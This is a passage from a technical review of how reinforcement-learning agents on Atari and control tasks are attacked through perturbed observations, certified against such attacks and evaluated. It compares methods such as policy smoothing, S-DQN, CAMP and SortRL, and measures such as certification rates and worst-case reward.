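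CROP bounds the return in two ways. The first finds which actions an attack of a given size could cause at each step and searches every resulting branch of the game. The lowest return found is a lower bound, at least if the game is deterministic. The number of branches can grow quickly, reaching about a million if an attacker can force either of two actions at 20 steps. The second method samples whole episodes with noise added to every observation.

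Policy smoothing, which Kumar, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2022, also samples noisy episodes. The attacker gets one ℓ2 budget τ for the entire episode and may divide it among the steps in any way. The agent sees one noisy copy of each observation and acts on it, without a vote. If R is its return without an attack and R′ its return under attack, then for any threshold C

$$\Pr[R' \ge C] \;\ge\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\Pr[R \ge C]\big) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\Big)$$

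The argument for image classification assumes that the attacker chooses a perturbation before the noise is added. It doesn't apply directly to games, where an attacker can see how earlier noise turned out and save the budget for a vulnerable moment. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting in this way doesn't weaken the guarantee. For the purpose of the bound, no such attacker is more harmful than one who uses the whole budget on the first observation.

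Suppose the agent returns 10 in 99% of noisy episodes and 0 in the rest, for an average of 9.9. With τ = σ, the guaranteed probability of returning 10 is 0.908, so the certified average is 9.08. With τ = 3σ, the certified average falls to 2.5. At σ = 0.1, a budget of 3σ is 0.3, which is too small to change every pixel of one frame by one grey level.

The bound contains neither the discount factor nor the number of steps, unlike Zhang and colleagues' bound from total variation distance. But if the attacker can perturb each of T steps by up to ε, the total budget is ε√T, so the guarantee weakens as episodes get longer.

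### Smoothed agents that can still play

A certificate is of little use if the noise ruins the agent's play. CROP and policy smoothing add the noise to an existing policy, and Sun and colleagues found that such agents lost much of their ordinary score. A noise level of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, far more than the perturbations that robust DQNs train against. On Pong, a RADIAL-DQN scored 21 without noise and −21 with it, even without an attack. On Freeway, the smoothed RADIAL-DQN scored 22.2 under PGD at every attack budget, which suggests that it always took the same action.

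Their remedy, S-DQN, puts a denoiser in front of the Q-network. The denoiser is a separate network that tries to restore the clean frame from the noisy one. Its training loss combines the squared difference between the restored and clean frames with the usual temporal-difference error, where the Q-value is computed from the restored frame and the target from clean frames. The temporal-difference error matters because a small object such as the ball has little effect on the squared difference but a large effect on the Q-values. The Q-network doesn't change. Training the denoiser took 300,000 frames and about 12 hours.

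The table gives average scores over five episodes, without an attack and under a gradient attack with a budget of 0.05 per pixel (about 13 grey levels). The noise level is 0.1 on Pong and Freeway and 0.05 on RoadRunner.

| Agent | Pong, no attack | Pong, attacked | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, attacked | RoadRunner, no attack | RoadRunner, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | 32.6 | 21.0 | 39,620 | 620 |
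| RADIAL-DQN with noise added | −21.0 | −21.0 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 13,420 | 3,180 |
| S-DQN on a standard DQN | 20.4 | 18.4 | 34.0 | 6.6 | 47,480 | 0 |
| S-DQN on RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 20.8 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 39,380 | 13,020 |

S-DQN recovers nearly all of the ordinary score. It withstands the attack best when the Q-network behind the denoiser is already robust, so smoothing supplements robust training here.

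Sun and colleagues attack the smoothed agents with a modified PGD that adds fresh noise at every gradient step, because ordinary PGD computes its gradients on a clean frame and these agents act only on noisy ones. The modified attack lowered scores much further. S-DQN on a standard DQN scored 32.0 on Freeway under ordinary PGD and 6.6 under the modified attack. On RoadRunner, it scored 17,740 under ordinary PGD and 0 under the modified attack.

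These scores under attack are not guarantees. The certified radii of S-DQN on RADIAL-DQN were only 0.104 on Pong, 0.113 on Freeway and 0.058 on RoadRunner, whereas a change of 0.05 in every pixel of one frame has an ℓ2 length of 4.2. Spread evenly over one frame, a change of 0.113 is about a third of a grey level per pixel. The radii are close to the most that a unanimous vote of 100 copies could certify, so more copies would probably increase them. Sun and colleagues also report radii of zero for several of CROP's agents, but they used 100 copies for those agents too, whereas CROP had used 10,000.

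They also bounded the return over 2,500 steps, using 1,000 noisy episodes. The columns show the ℓ2 budget for each step.

| Game | Agent | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN with noise added | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong | S-DQN on RADIAL-DQN | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN with noise added | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Freeway | S-DQN on RADIAL-DQN | 31 | 29 | 28 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN with noise added | 9,400 | 2,295 | 2,100 |
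| RoadRunner | S-DQN on RADIAL-DQN | 36,200 | 21,612 | 14,001 |

The guaranteed score of 18 on Pong is for a small attack budget of 0.005, which lets the attacker change only one pixel per step by little more than one grey level. As in policy smoothing, these bounds are for an agent that acts on a single noisy copy of the observation, so they don't apply directly to the voting agent in the previous table.

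The RoadRunner bounds at budgets of 0.003 and above are doubtful. The published numbers are consistent with a guarantee on the median score. At a budget of 0.005 per step, such a guarantee requires a score that all but about one in several million noisy episodes reach. But a sample of 1,000 episodes can show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 episodes fall below the lowest score in the sample. Sun and colleagues correct for sampling error, but they apply the correction before the shift by τ/σ, so it hardly affects such an extreme percentile.

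### Training for a larger certificate

S-DQN learns to cope with noise, but its loss contains nothing that directly widens the lead of the best action. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, add such a term. They derive a radius for each step that grows with the gap between the two highest expected Q-values under noise, and their method, called CAMP (certified-radius-maximizing policy), penalises gaps that are too small:

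$$L_{\text{robust}} = \lambda \max\big\{0,\ \eta - \big[Q(s+\varepsilon, a_1) - Q(s+\varepsilon, a_2)\big]\big\}$$

Here ε is the random noise, a₁ and a₂ are the two highest-scoring actions on the noisy observation, η is the desired gap between their scores, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With η = 1, a gap of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.6λ, and a gap above 1 gives no penalty.

Like SA-DQN's hinge loss, this penalty can inflate the Q-values. Wang and colleagues found that adding it to the ordinary DQN loss made training unstable, so they train two networks. A reference network learns Q-values from noisy observations with the ordinary loss. A primary network is trained to match the reference network's softmax probabilities, with the gap penalty added, so its inflated values never enter the Q-learning targets. They also use the reference network to check that the primary network's first choice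 is better than its second, because the penalty would otherwise reinforce a mistake.

Fischer and colleagues' student network separates the two tasks similarly, but CAMP's two networks take turns playing and each fills its own replay buffer. The reference network therefore doesn't depend entirely on experience the primary network gathers.

The per-step radius is only a training aid, because it is derived for an optimal policy and a learned network may not be optimal. After training, Wang and colleagues certify the primary network by policy smoothing, which gives a guarantee that holds regardless of how the network was trained. They report certified expected returns of up to twice those of the baselines, again against an attacker with a single ℓ2 budget for the whole episode.

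### Guarantees for a cautious objective

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, bound a quantity that gives bad episodes more weight, the exponential utility

$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big], \qquad \beta < 0$$

A policy that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has an average return of 9. Its utility is 8.4 at β = −0.1 and 4.5 at β = −0.5. A policy that always returns 5 is therefore preferable at β = −0.5.

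The certificate again concerns a policy that acts on noisy observations. It considers every distribution over episodes within a fixed statistical distance of the unattacked one, instead of searching through attacks. With total variation distance and a budget ε in the ℓ1 norm, that distance is 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. The set includes distributions that no attack can produce, which can only lower the minimum, so the result is still a valid lower bound. This bound is also much easier to compute, because the problem reduces to choosing two numbers, whatever the size of the observation.

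The derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Policy smoothing's theorem suggests that the bound would still hold if the attacker spread the same budget over later steps, but the paper assumes this without proving it.

On Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-replacement problem, policies trained with some risk aversion generally had higher certified bounds than policies trained for the average return, especially at larger budgets. This was true even when the certified quantity was the ordinary average. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again, because the policies became overly cautious. The parameter β used in training is thus a setting to tune, and its best value need not match the β used for evaluation. (The paper calls itself the first effort to improve such certificates, but S-DQN and CAMP came earlier.)

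The Lunar Lander tests use noise of 0.05 and budgets up to 1. If the smoothing noise is also 0.05, the total variation limit already reaches 0.95 at an ℓ1 budget of 0.2, which means the attacker is allowed to replace nearly all episodes with the worst ones in the calculation. The comparison is therefore informative mainly for small budgets.

### Building the limit into the network

Smoothing limits how fast the vote can change by blurring the input, which costs many network runs per decision. A network can instead have the limit built into its architecture. A function is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if changing every input by at most ε changes every output by at most ε. SortRL, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a policy network with this property. Each unit shifts its inputs x by its own biases b, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and adds them up with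 fixed-rank weights:

$$h = \sum_i w_i\,\text{sort}_i\big(|x + b|\big), \qquad \sum_i |w_i| \le 1$$

If each input to a unit changes by at most ε, each absolute value changes by at most ε, and so does the value at each rank when they are sorted from largest to smallest. The magnitudes of the weights sum to at most 1, so the unit's output also changes by at most ε. For example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, no biases, and inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, the output is 0.41. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the output stays between 0.31 and 0.51. The same limit holds for every layer, and therefore for the whole network.

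Sorting keeps the network expressive. A ReLU network can compute the larger of two inputs as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), but the difference x₂ − x₁ can change by 2ε when each input changes by ε, which exceeds the Lipschitz limit. A sorting unit can output the larger of two positive inputs directly, with weights of 1 and 0.

The certified radius follows at once. A perturbation of size ε can lower the top score by ε and raise the next by ε, so the greedy action is safe if

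$$\epsilon < \tfrac12\,(z_1 - z_2)$$

If the top two actions score 2.0 and 1.0, the radius is 0.5, and a gap of about 0.008 is enough to withstand a change of 1/255. The test needs one run of the network. The radius applies to each pixel separately, so it doesn't shrink on a larger screen. Nie and colleagues tested SortRL on classic control tasks and video games and reported better robustness than earlier methods at several attack strengths. Those comparisons measure performance under attack, and only the gap between action scores provides a guarantee.

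The Lipschitz constraint limits what the scores can express. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an action's score can differ by at most 1 between any two screens, however different they are. The network also can't add up weak evidence from many pixels. In the earlier linear example, the gap between two scores had weights averaging 0.04 over 7,056 pixels, or 282 in total. The weights in a gap between two 1-Lipschitz scores can total at most 2. Training has to find wide gaps within that limit, and states close to others with a different best action will still fail the test.

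For a policy that samples its actions, Lipschitz networks can give a useful bound on the lost return, which the other certificates did not. If each logit can change by at most 1/255, the total variation distance is at most 0.002. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the corrected form of Zhang and colleagues' bound then allows a loss of about 39, well below the possible 200. But the odds between two actions can differ by at most a factor of 7.4 from one screen to another, which limits how strongly the policy can respond to its input. Multiplying all logits by 5 would let the odds change by a factor of about 22,000, but would raise the bound on the loss to 196.

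## Checking whether a policy is robust

An evaluation needs several measurements because no single one gives an Atari policy's worst-case return. A score under attack is an upper limit on that return, and a certified bound is a lower limit. The gap between the two is often wide.

### The order of an evaluation

1. Fix the perturbation budget, the preprocessing and the action rule. The Atari agents that Oikarinen and colleagues trained see one 84 by 84 frame at a time, so an attacker controls 7,056 pixel values per decision, a quarter as many as in a stack of four frames. A greedy and a sampling version of the same policy are different agents and need separate tests.
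2. Measure the return without an attack. A policy that always takes the same action is perfectly stable, and only its ordinary return can expose it.
3. Attack the policy with several methods, at several budgets, and keep the lowest score at each budget. The lowest of several noisy averages tends to be too low, so the strongest attack needs a second run on fresh episodes.
4. Compute certificates and set them beside the attacked scores, as Wu, Li and colleagues did in *CROP* (2021) to see how tight their bounds were. An attacked return clearly below a certified one means that one of the two calculations is wrong.
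5. Train the agent again from new random starting weights and repeat the tests.

Published error margins often cover only the variation between episodes. For example, SA-DQN scores 44,300 on RoadRunner under attack, with a standard error of 1,753. That error is calculated from 20 episodes and doesn't show how much the score would vary if the agent were retrained. If a training method fails in one run out of five, three runs will all succeed about half the time, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

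For PPO on simulated robots, Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and Sun and colleagues trained 15, and both reported the median agent. Reporting the median is fairer than reporting the best agent, but the median of 17 agents can look fine even if eight of them failed.

### The action certification rate

The action certification rate (ACR) is the share of decisions that no allowed perturbation can change, as far as the bounds can prove. In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023), Nie and colleagues compute it by running the policy without an attack, collecting N states and counting those with a certified action:

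$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\Big\{i : \underline{z}_{a^*}(s_i) > \max_{b \ne a^*} \overline{z}_b(s_i)\Big\}\Big|$$

Here a* is the greedy action in state s_i, and the bars mark the lower and upper limits on each action's score.

In a deterministic game, a rate of 100% guarantees the score for the episodes tested. Zhang and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't cover other starting positions, even for their Pong agent, which reached 100%.

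Below 100%, the guarantee on the score disappears quickly. A rate of 99% over 2,000 steps still leaves 20 decisions open, enough for about a million different games if each could go two ways, and more if a changed action leads to further uncertified decisions. (Zhang and colleagues' printed formula swaps the base and the exponent, which would give only 400.)

The certification rate also depends on the bounding method and on the frames collected, so rates from different papers are hard to compare. For SA-DQN on RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues reported 48%, Oikarinen and colleagues 60%, and Li and colleagues 82%.

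### Absolute and greedy worst-case reward

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two measures that count points instead of decisions. Both use the set of actions that the bounds cannot rule out, which is also the reachable set in WocaR-RL:

$$\Gamma(s) = \Big\{a : \overline{z}_a(s) \ge \max_b \underline{z}_b(s)\Big\}$$

The absolute worst-case reward (AWC) is the lowest total score over every sequence of actions from these sets:

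$$\text{AWC} = \min_{a_0 \in \Gamma(s_0),\ a_1 \in \Gamma(s_1),\ \dots}\ \sum_t r_t$$

If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, AWC is a lower bound on the true worst case, because the search includes every game an attacker could cause. The bound can fail if the environment is random. For example, if an action earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, a search that tries it once and gets 10 overstates its average of 5. The bound can also fail for a policy that samples its actions, because such a policy sometimes takes actions outside Γ.

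AWC takes too long to compute for a whole Atari game. The greedy worst-case reward (GWC) replaces the search with a single game:

1. Compute each action's score on the clean observation, along with its lower and upper limits.
2. Find the set Γ of actions that the limits cannot rule out.
3. Take the action in Γ with the lowest clean score.
4. Add the reward to the total, and repeat from the next state until the game ends.

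The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the game. For A3C, the algorithm compares action probabilities instead of Q-values. The intervals for these probabilities can overlap even when bounds on the logits certify the action, so a version that used logits would rule out more actions.

In a deterministic setting, the measures are related as follows:

$$\text{AWC} \le \text{true worst case} \le \text{score under any attack}, \qquad \text{AWC} \le \text{GWC}$$

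GWC can be higher or lower than the true worst-case return. In the earlier cliff-path example, the agent's Q-values are 10 for walking on, 9.9 for stepping towards the edge and 8 for stopping. If an attacker can force any of these actions, GWC assumes the agent is made to stop and is therefore 8, although forcing two steps towards the edge would reduce the return to 0. If no perturbation can change the action but the bounds are too loose to prove it, GWC is still 8, while the true worst case is 10. GWC is therefore an estimate, and it certifies the worst case only when every action along the way is certified, in which case it equals the unattacked score.

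### The RoadRunner case

The results for SA-DQN on RoadRunner show how much these measures can differ. RADIAL-DQN, trained with the overlap loss, is shown for comparison. All figures except the unattacked score are for a budget of 1/255.

| Agent | Game | No attack | PGD | Certified actions | GWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | RoadRunner | 45,870 | 44,300 | 60.2% | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | RoadRunner | 44,495 | 44,445 | 99.4% | 45,770 |
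| SA-DQN | Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% | 21.0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% | 21.0 |

The two RoadRunner agents appear equally robust when tested only with PGD. But this attack is untargeted, so it may have missed harmful perturbations or made the agents switch to actions that are nearly as good.

At this certification rate, about four actions in ten are uncertified. Some of them may be vulnerable to attack, while for others the bounds may be too wide to prove they are safe. GWC treats them all as vulnerable and takes the lowest-rated action each time. With so many bad moves, the agent failed to score in any of the 20 games. Those moves also lead it into unfamiliar states, where the bounds may certify fewer actions than in the states it usually visits.

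All three results can therefore be correct, and together they place the agent's worst-case score between 0 and about 44,300. Other attacks narrow this range only slightly. Liang and colleagues used the learned adversary PA-AD to lower SA-DQN's score at this budget to 38,432. The GWC of 0 may be far too pessimistic, but nobody has proved a higher lower bound for this agent.

Results on Pong show that the share of uncertified actions matters less than where they occur. RADIAL-DQN leaves about one action in ten uncertified on Pong, but taking the worst of them doesn't lower its reward, perhaps because many moves don't matter while the ball is far away. Oikarinen and colleagues cite Pong and Freeway as games where GWC reflects robustness better than the certification rate does. On Freeway, RADIAL-DQN has the lower certification rate but the higher GWC. On Pong, however, the two agents' GWC scores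 are equal, and only the attack at 5/255 separates them.

### A small test of the greedy shortcut

Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with AWC on a task short enough for a full search. They checked whether their RADIAL-DQN agent would score its first point within 80 steps of Freeway, a game where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. They used budgets between 1 and 1.5 grey levels, with 20 games at each.

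At budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, GWC and AWC agreed in every game. At 1.3 and 1.4, they agreed in 37 of 40 games. In the other three, GWC counted a point that the full search showed an attacker might prevent. The certification rate followed AWC less closely.

This supports the shortcut only for an easy case. The agent had robust training, and at a budget of one grey level the bounds certify 99.8% of its actions, so there are few alternative games to search. Freeway also has no obvious traps. The worst move at any moment is usually the one that keeps the chicken from crossing, and a greedy choice will find it. In RoadRunner or on the cliff path, a move that looks harmless can lead to disaster later. The test also compares GWC with AWC rather than with the true worst case, so it doesn't show how much loose bounds distort both.

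### False signs of robustness

Scores sometimes rise under attack, as RADIAL-PPO's did on the training levels of CoinRun and Jumper. The increases are small enough to be chance, but Oikarinen and colleagues take them as a sign that untargeted PGD is a weak attack.

A score that rises with the budget is a clearer warning that an attack is missing stronger perturbations, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Li and colleagues tested the version of SA-DQN trained with gradient attacks on Freeway. At budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255, the agent scored 21.1, 21.3 and 21.8 points against MinBest, an attack that also lowers the probability of the chosen action. Against PGD, it scored 23.4, 20.6 and 7.6. With MinBest alone, the agent's score would have seemed almost unaffected by the budget. Taking the lowest score from any attack at each budget or a smaller one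 gives 21.1, 20.6 and 7.6.

For standard A3C agents, both PGD and GWC results can mislead. These agents withstood PGD attacks at 1/255 without robust training, but their GWC scores were −21.0 on Pong, 0.5 on BankHeist and 0 on RoadRunner. The low scores don't prove that the agents are fragile, because the bounds certified none of their actions. If the bounds rule out no action, GWC plays the agent's lowest-rated action at every step, which would give almost any competent agent a low score. A targeted attack or a learned adversary would be a better test.

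An attack also has to account for the defence. Sun and colleagues' smoothed agent looked fairly robust on RoadRunner, but its score fell to zero when they included the smoothing noise in the attack's calculations.

The mildest meaningful test of a policy uses an attack budget no larger than the one used in training. Sun and colleagues tested robust DQN agents at larger budgets. They scaled each score so that 1 represents excellent play, and averaged the scores over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner.

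| Agent | No attack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.302 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.770 | 0.337 | 0.210 |
| WocaR-DQN | 0.865 | 0.617 | 0.218 | 0.204 | 0.216 |

A budget of 0.01 is about two and a half grey levels, and 0.03 is nearly eight. The averages level off near 0.2, though no robustness remains. At a budget of 0.05, RADIAL-DQN loses every point on Pong, scores almost nothing on RoadRunner and gets 21 on Freeway. That Freeway score alone contributes about 0.2 to the average, and an agent can probably reach it by always moving forward.

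A claim that a policy is robust at 1/255 can still be true if the policy collapses at these larger budgets, but the collapse shows how little margin the policy has beyond 1/255. That margin varies between methods. On RoadRunner at 20/255, Nie and colleagues' SortRL scored 32,433, and the best agent from Wu and Vorobeychik's curriculum scored 25,325.

### Learned attackers need tuning for each policy

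The training settings that make a learned adversary strong against one agent often make it weak against another. To test this, Andam and colleagues trained agents with six robust methods on simulated robots with continuous actions, then trained a PA-AD adversary against each agent under 432 combinations of settings. They measured how much the strongest 5% of combinations, about 22 per agent, overlapped between agents.

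Andam and colleagues compared agents using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of combinations that two sets share by the number that appear in either. If two sets of 22 share four combinations, the similarity is 4/40, or 0.1. They found low similarity between agents, so a researcher who tunes an attacker on an old method and reuses it on a new one may make the new method look better than it is.

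The main comparison used 2,328 trained attackers per agent: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with a separately trained Q-function. Earlier studies had typically used between 30 and 200. Evaluating the six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot. A random search over as many as 56 settings required less computation, and its best attack came close to the strongest one from the full grid but never beat it.

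Andam and colleagues also argue against averaging over all attackers, because an agent can have the best average and still do very badly against a few of them. They report the agent's minimum result and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the fraction α of attackers against which the agent does worst. With 2,328 attackers and α = 0.01, CVaR averages the 23 worst results. The choice of α can change how methods rank. On the Walker2d robot, their own method was best for α up to 0.02, but training with a penalty on changed actions was better above that.

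Two features of the study could hide failures. Each attacker's result is an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes. If an attack reduces the return from 3,000 to 0 in one episode out of five, the interquartile mean is still 3,000. Andam and colleagues also used the same full set of attackers to choose each method's final training settings and to evaluate the resulting agents.

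Nobody has repeated the study with discrete actions. Learned attackers on Atari also have training settings, so the problem probably exists there, but its size is unknown. Shared code is a more general risk. Andam and colleagues found an error in the noisy gradient search of one early robustness codebase, and later codebases built on it had inherited the error.

### What RoAd-RL adds

The RoAd-RL library, from Mohan and colleagues, puts policies, attacks, defences and measures into one framework, so that each defence is tested with the same attacks, budgets and random seeds. Its first benchmark covers two small tasks, LunarLander with 8 inputs and highway driving with 25. Four of its six agents, two DQN and two PPO, have discrete actions. The benchmark tests each agent with one of three gradient attacks or no attack, and with one of seven defences or no defence, which gives 192 combinations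 of 600 episodes each.

The defences leave the network alone and process its input, for example by averaging the last three observations or rounding values. The main measure is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the same area without an attack or a defence:

$$\text{normalised AUC} = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max} R_0} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} R(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

R₀ is the clean return, and the largest budget is 0.05. A value of 1 means no loss on average, but the average can hide a collapse at a particular budget. For example, if the returns at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05 are 200, 200, 180, 100 and 0, the value is still 0.53 even though the return at the largest budget is 0.

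The table gives the results for the agents with discrete actions under PGD.

| Agent | No defence | Averaging | Rounding | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

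Several defences do more harm than the attack. The detector replaces observations it flags as suspicious with the last unflagged one. This lowers the LunarLander DQN's result to about −2.02 under all three attacks, so the damage comes from the detector. Results can be negative because crashes earn negative returns. Averaging helps the DQN slightly against PGD but hurts it against an attack that changes only the two most influential inputs.

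The PPO results probably don't show robustness. On LunarLander, the policy was weak even without an attack, and Mohan and colleagues suggest that small perturbations acted as helpful noise. Dividing by the low clean return then magnifies any change. On the highway task, PPO scored exactly 1.000 in every combination of attack and defence. A policy that ignores its observations would get the same score, and counting the actions PPO took would show whether it ignores them.

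The attacks are also fairly weak. Against the LunarLander DQN, the one-step attack did more damage than PGD (0.793 compared with 0.848), so PGD's small default steps probably missed more damaging perturbations. RoAd-RL applies each attack before the defence and gives the attack access only to the policy, so these attacks aren't designed to get past the defence. RoAd-RL makes comparisons between input defences easier to reproduce, but it doesn't yet include adversarial training, certificates or learned adversaries.

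### The main methods on four games

Li and colleagues tested the main robust DQN methods under the same conditions. Each score below is an average over 50 games. Each attacked score is the lower result under PGD and MinBest. The robust agents are the versions trained with bounds on the network's outputs.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | Certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
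| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0% |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.6 | 100% |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 4.9 | 90% |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 98% |
| Pong | CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 99% |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 100% |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 99.8% |
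| Freeway | WocaR-DQN | 30.8 | 31.0 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 99% |
| Freeway | CAR-DQN | 33.2 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 27.6 | 98% |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,317 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,209 | 1,030 | 99% |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,329 | 733 | 98% |
| BankHeist | WocaR-DQN | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,302 | 1,041 | 99% |
| BankHeist | CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,347 | 1,332 | 1,191 | 97% |
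| RoadRunner | DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 | 82% |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,036 | 23,248 | 99% |
| RoadRunner | WocaR-DQN | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 | 96% |
| RoadRunner | CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 47,526 | 28,588 | 15,592 | 76% |

At an attack budget of 1/255, every robust agent keeps at least 96% of its unattacked score, so results at this budget are too close to rank the agents by robustness. They mainly show whether an agent was trained for robustness. At 5/255, CAR-DQN leads on Pong and BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN leads on RoadRunner, and RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN tie on Freeway.

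Using a second attack matters because two attacks with the same aim can produce very different scores. On Pong at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scored a perfect 21.0 under PGD but 4.9 under MinBest. On BankHeist, it scored 1,093 under PGD and 733 under MinBest.

The comparison isn't neutral, because Li and colleagues developed CAR-DQN themselves. They had to retrain WocaR-DQN because its original code prepares the game frames differently. For SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, they tested the originally released agents, so those rows don't show how much results vary between training runs.

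Neither attack plans ahead. PA-AD does, and it often lowered scores much further than PGD in Liang and colleagues' tests at 3/255. Two of the four games also have a score range too small to show small differences in skill. A perfect agent scores 21 on Pong, and the best agents here reach about 34 on Freeway. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers chose these games because they are easy for Q-learning. All the agents in the table are greedy DQNs, so their scores can't be carried over to a policy that samples from its action probabilities.
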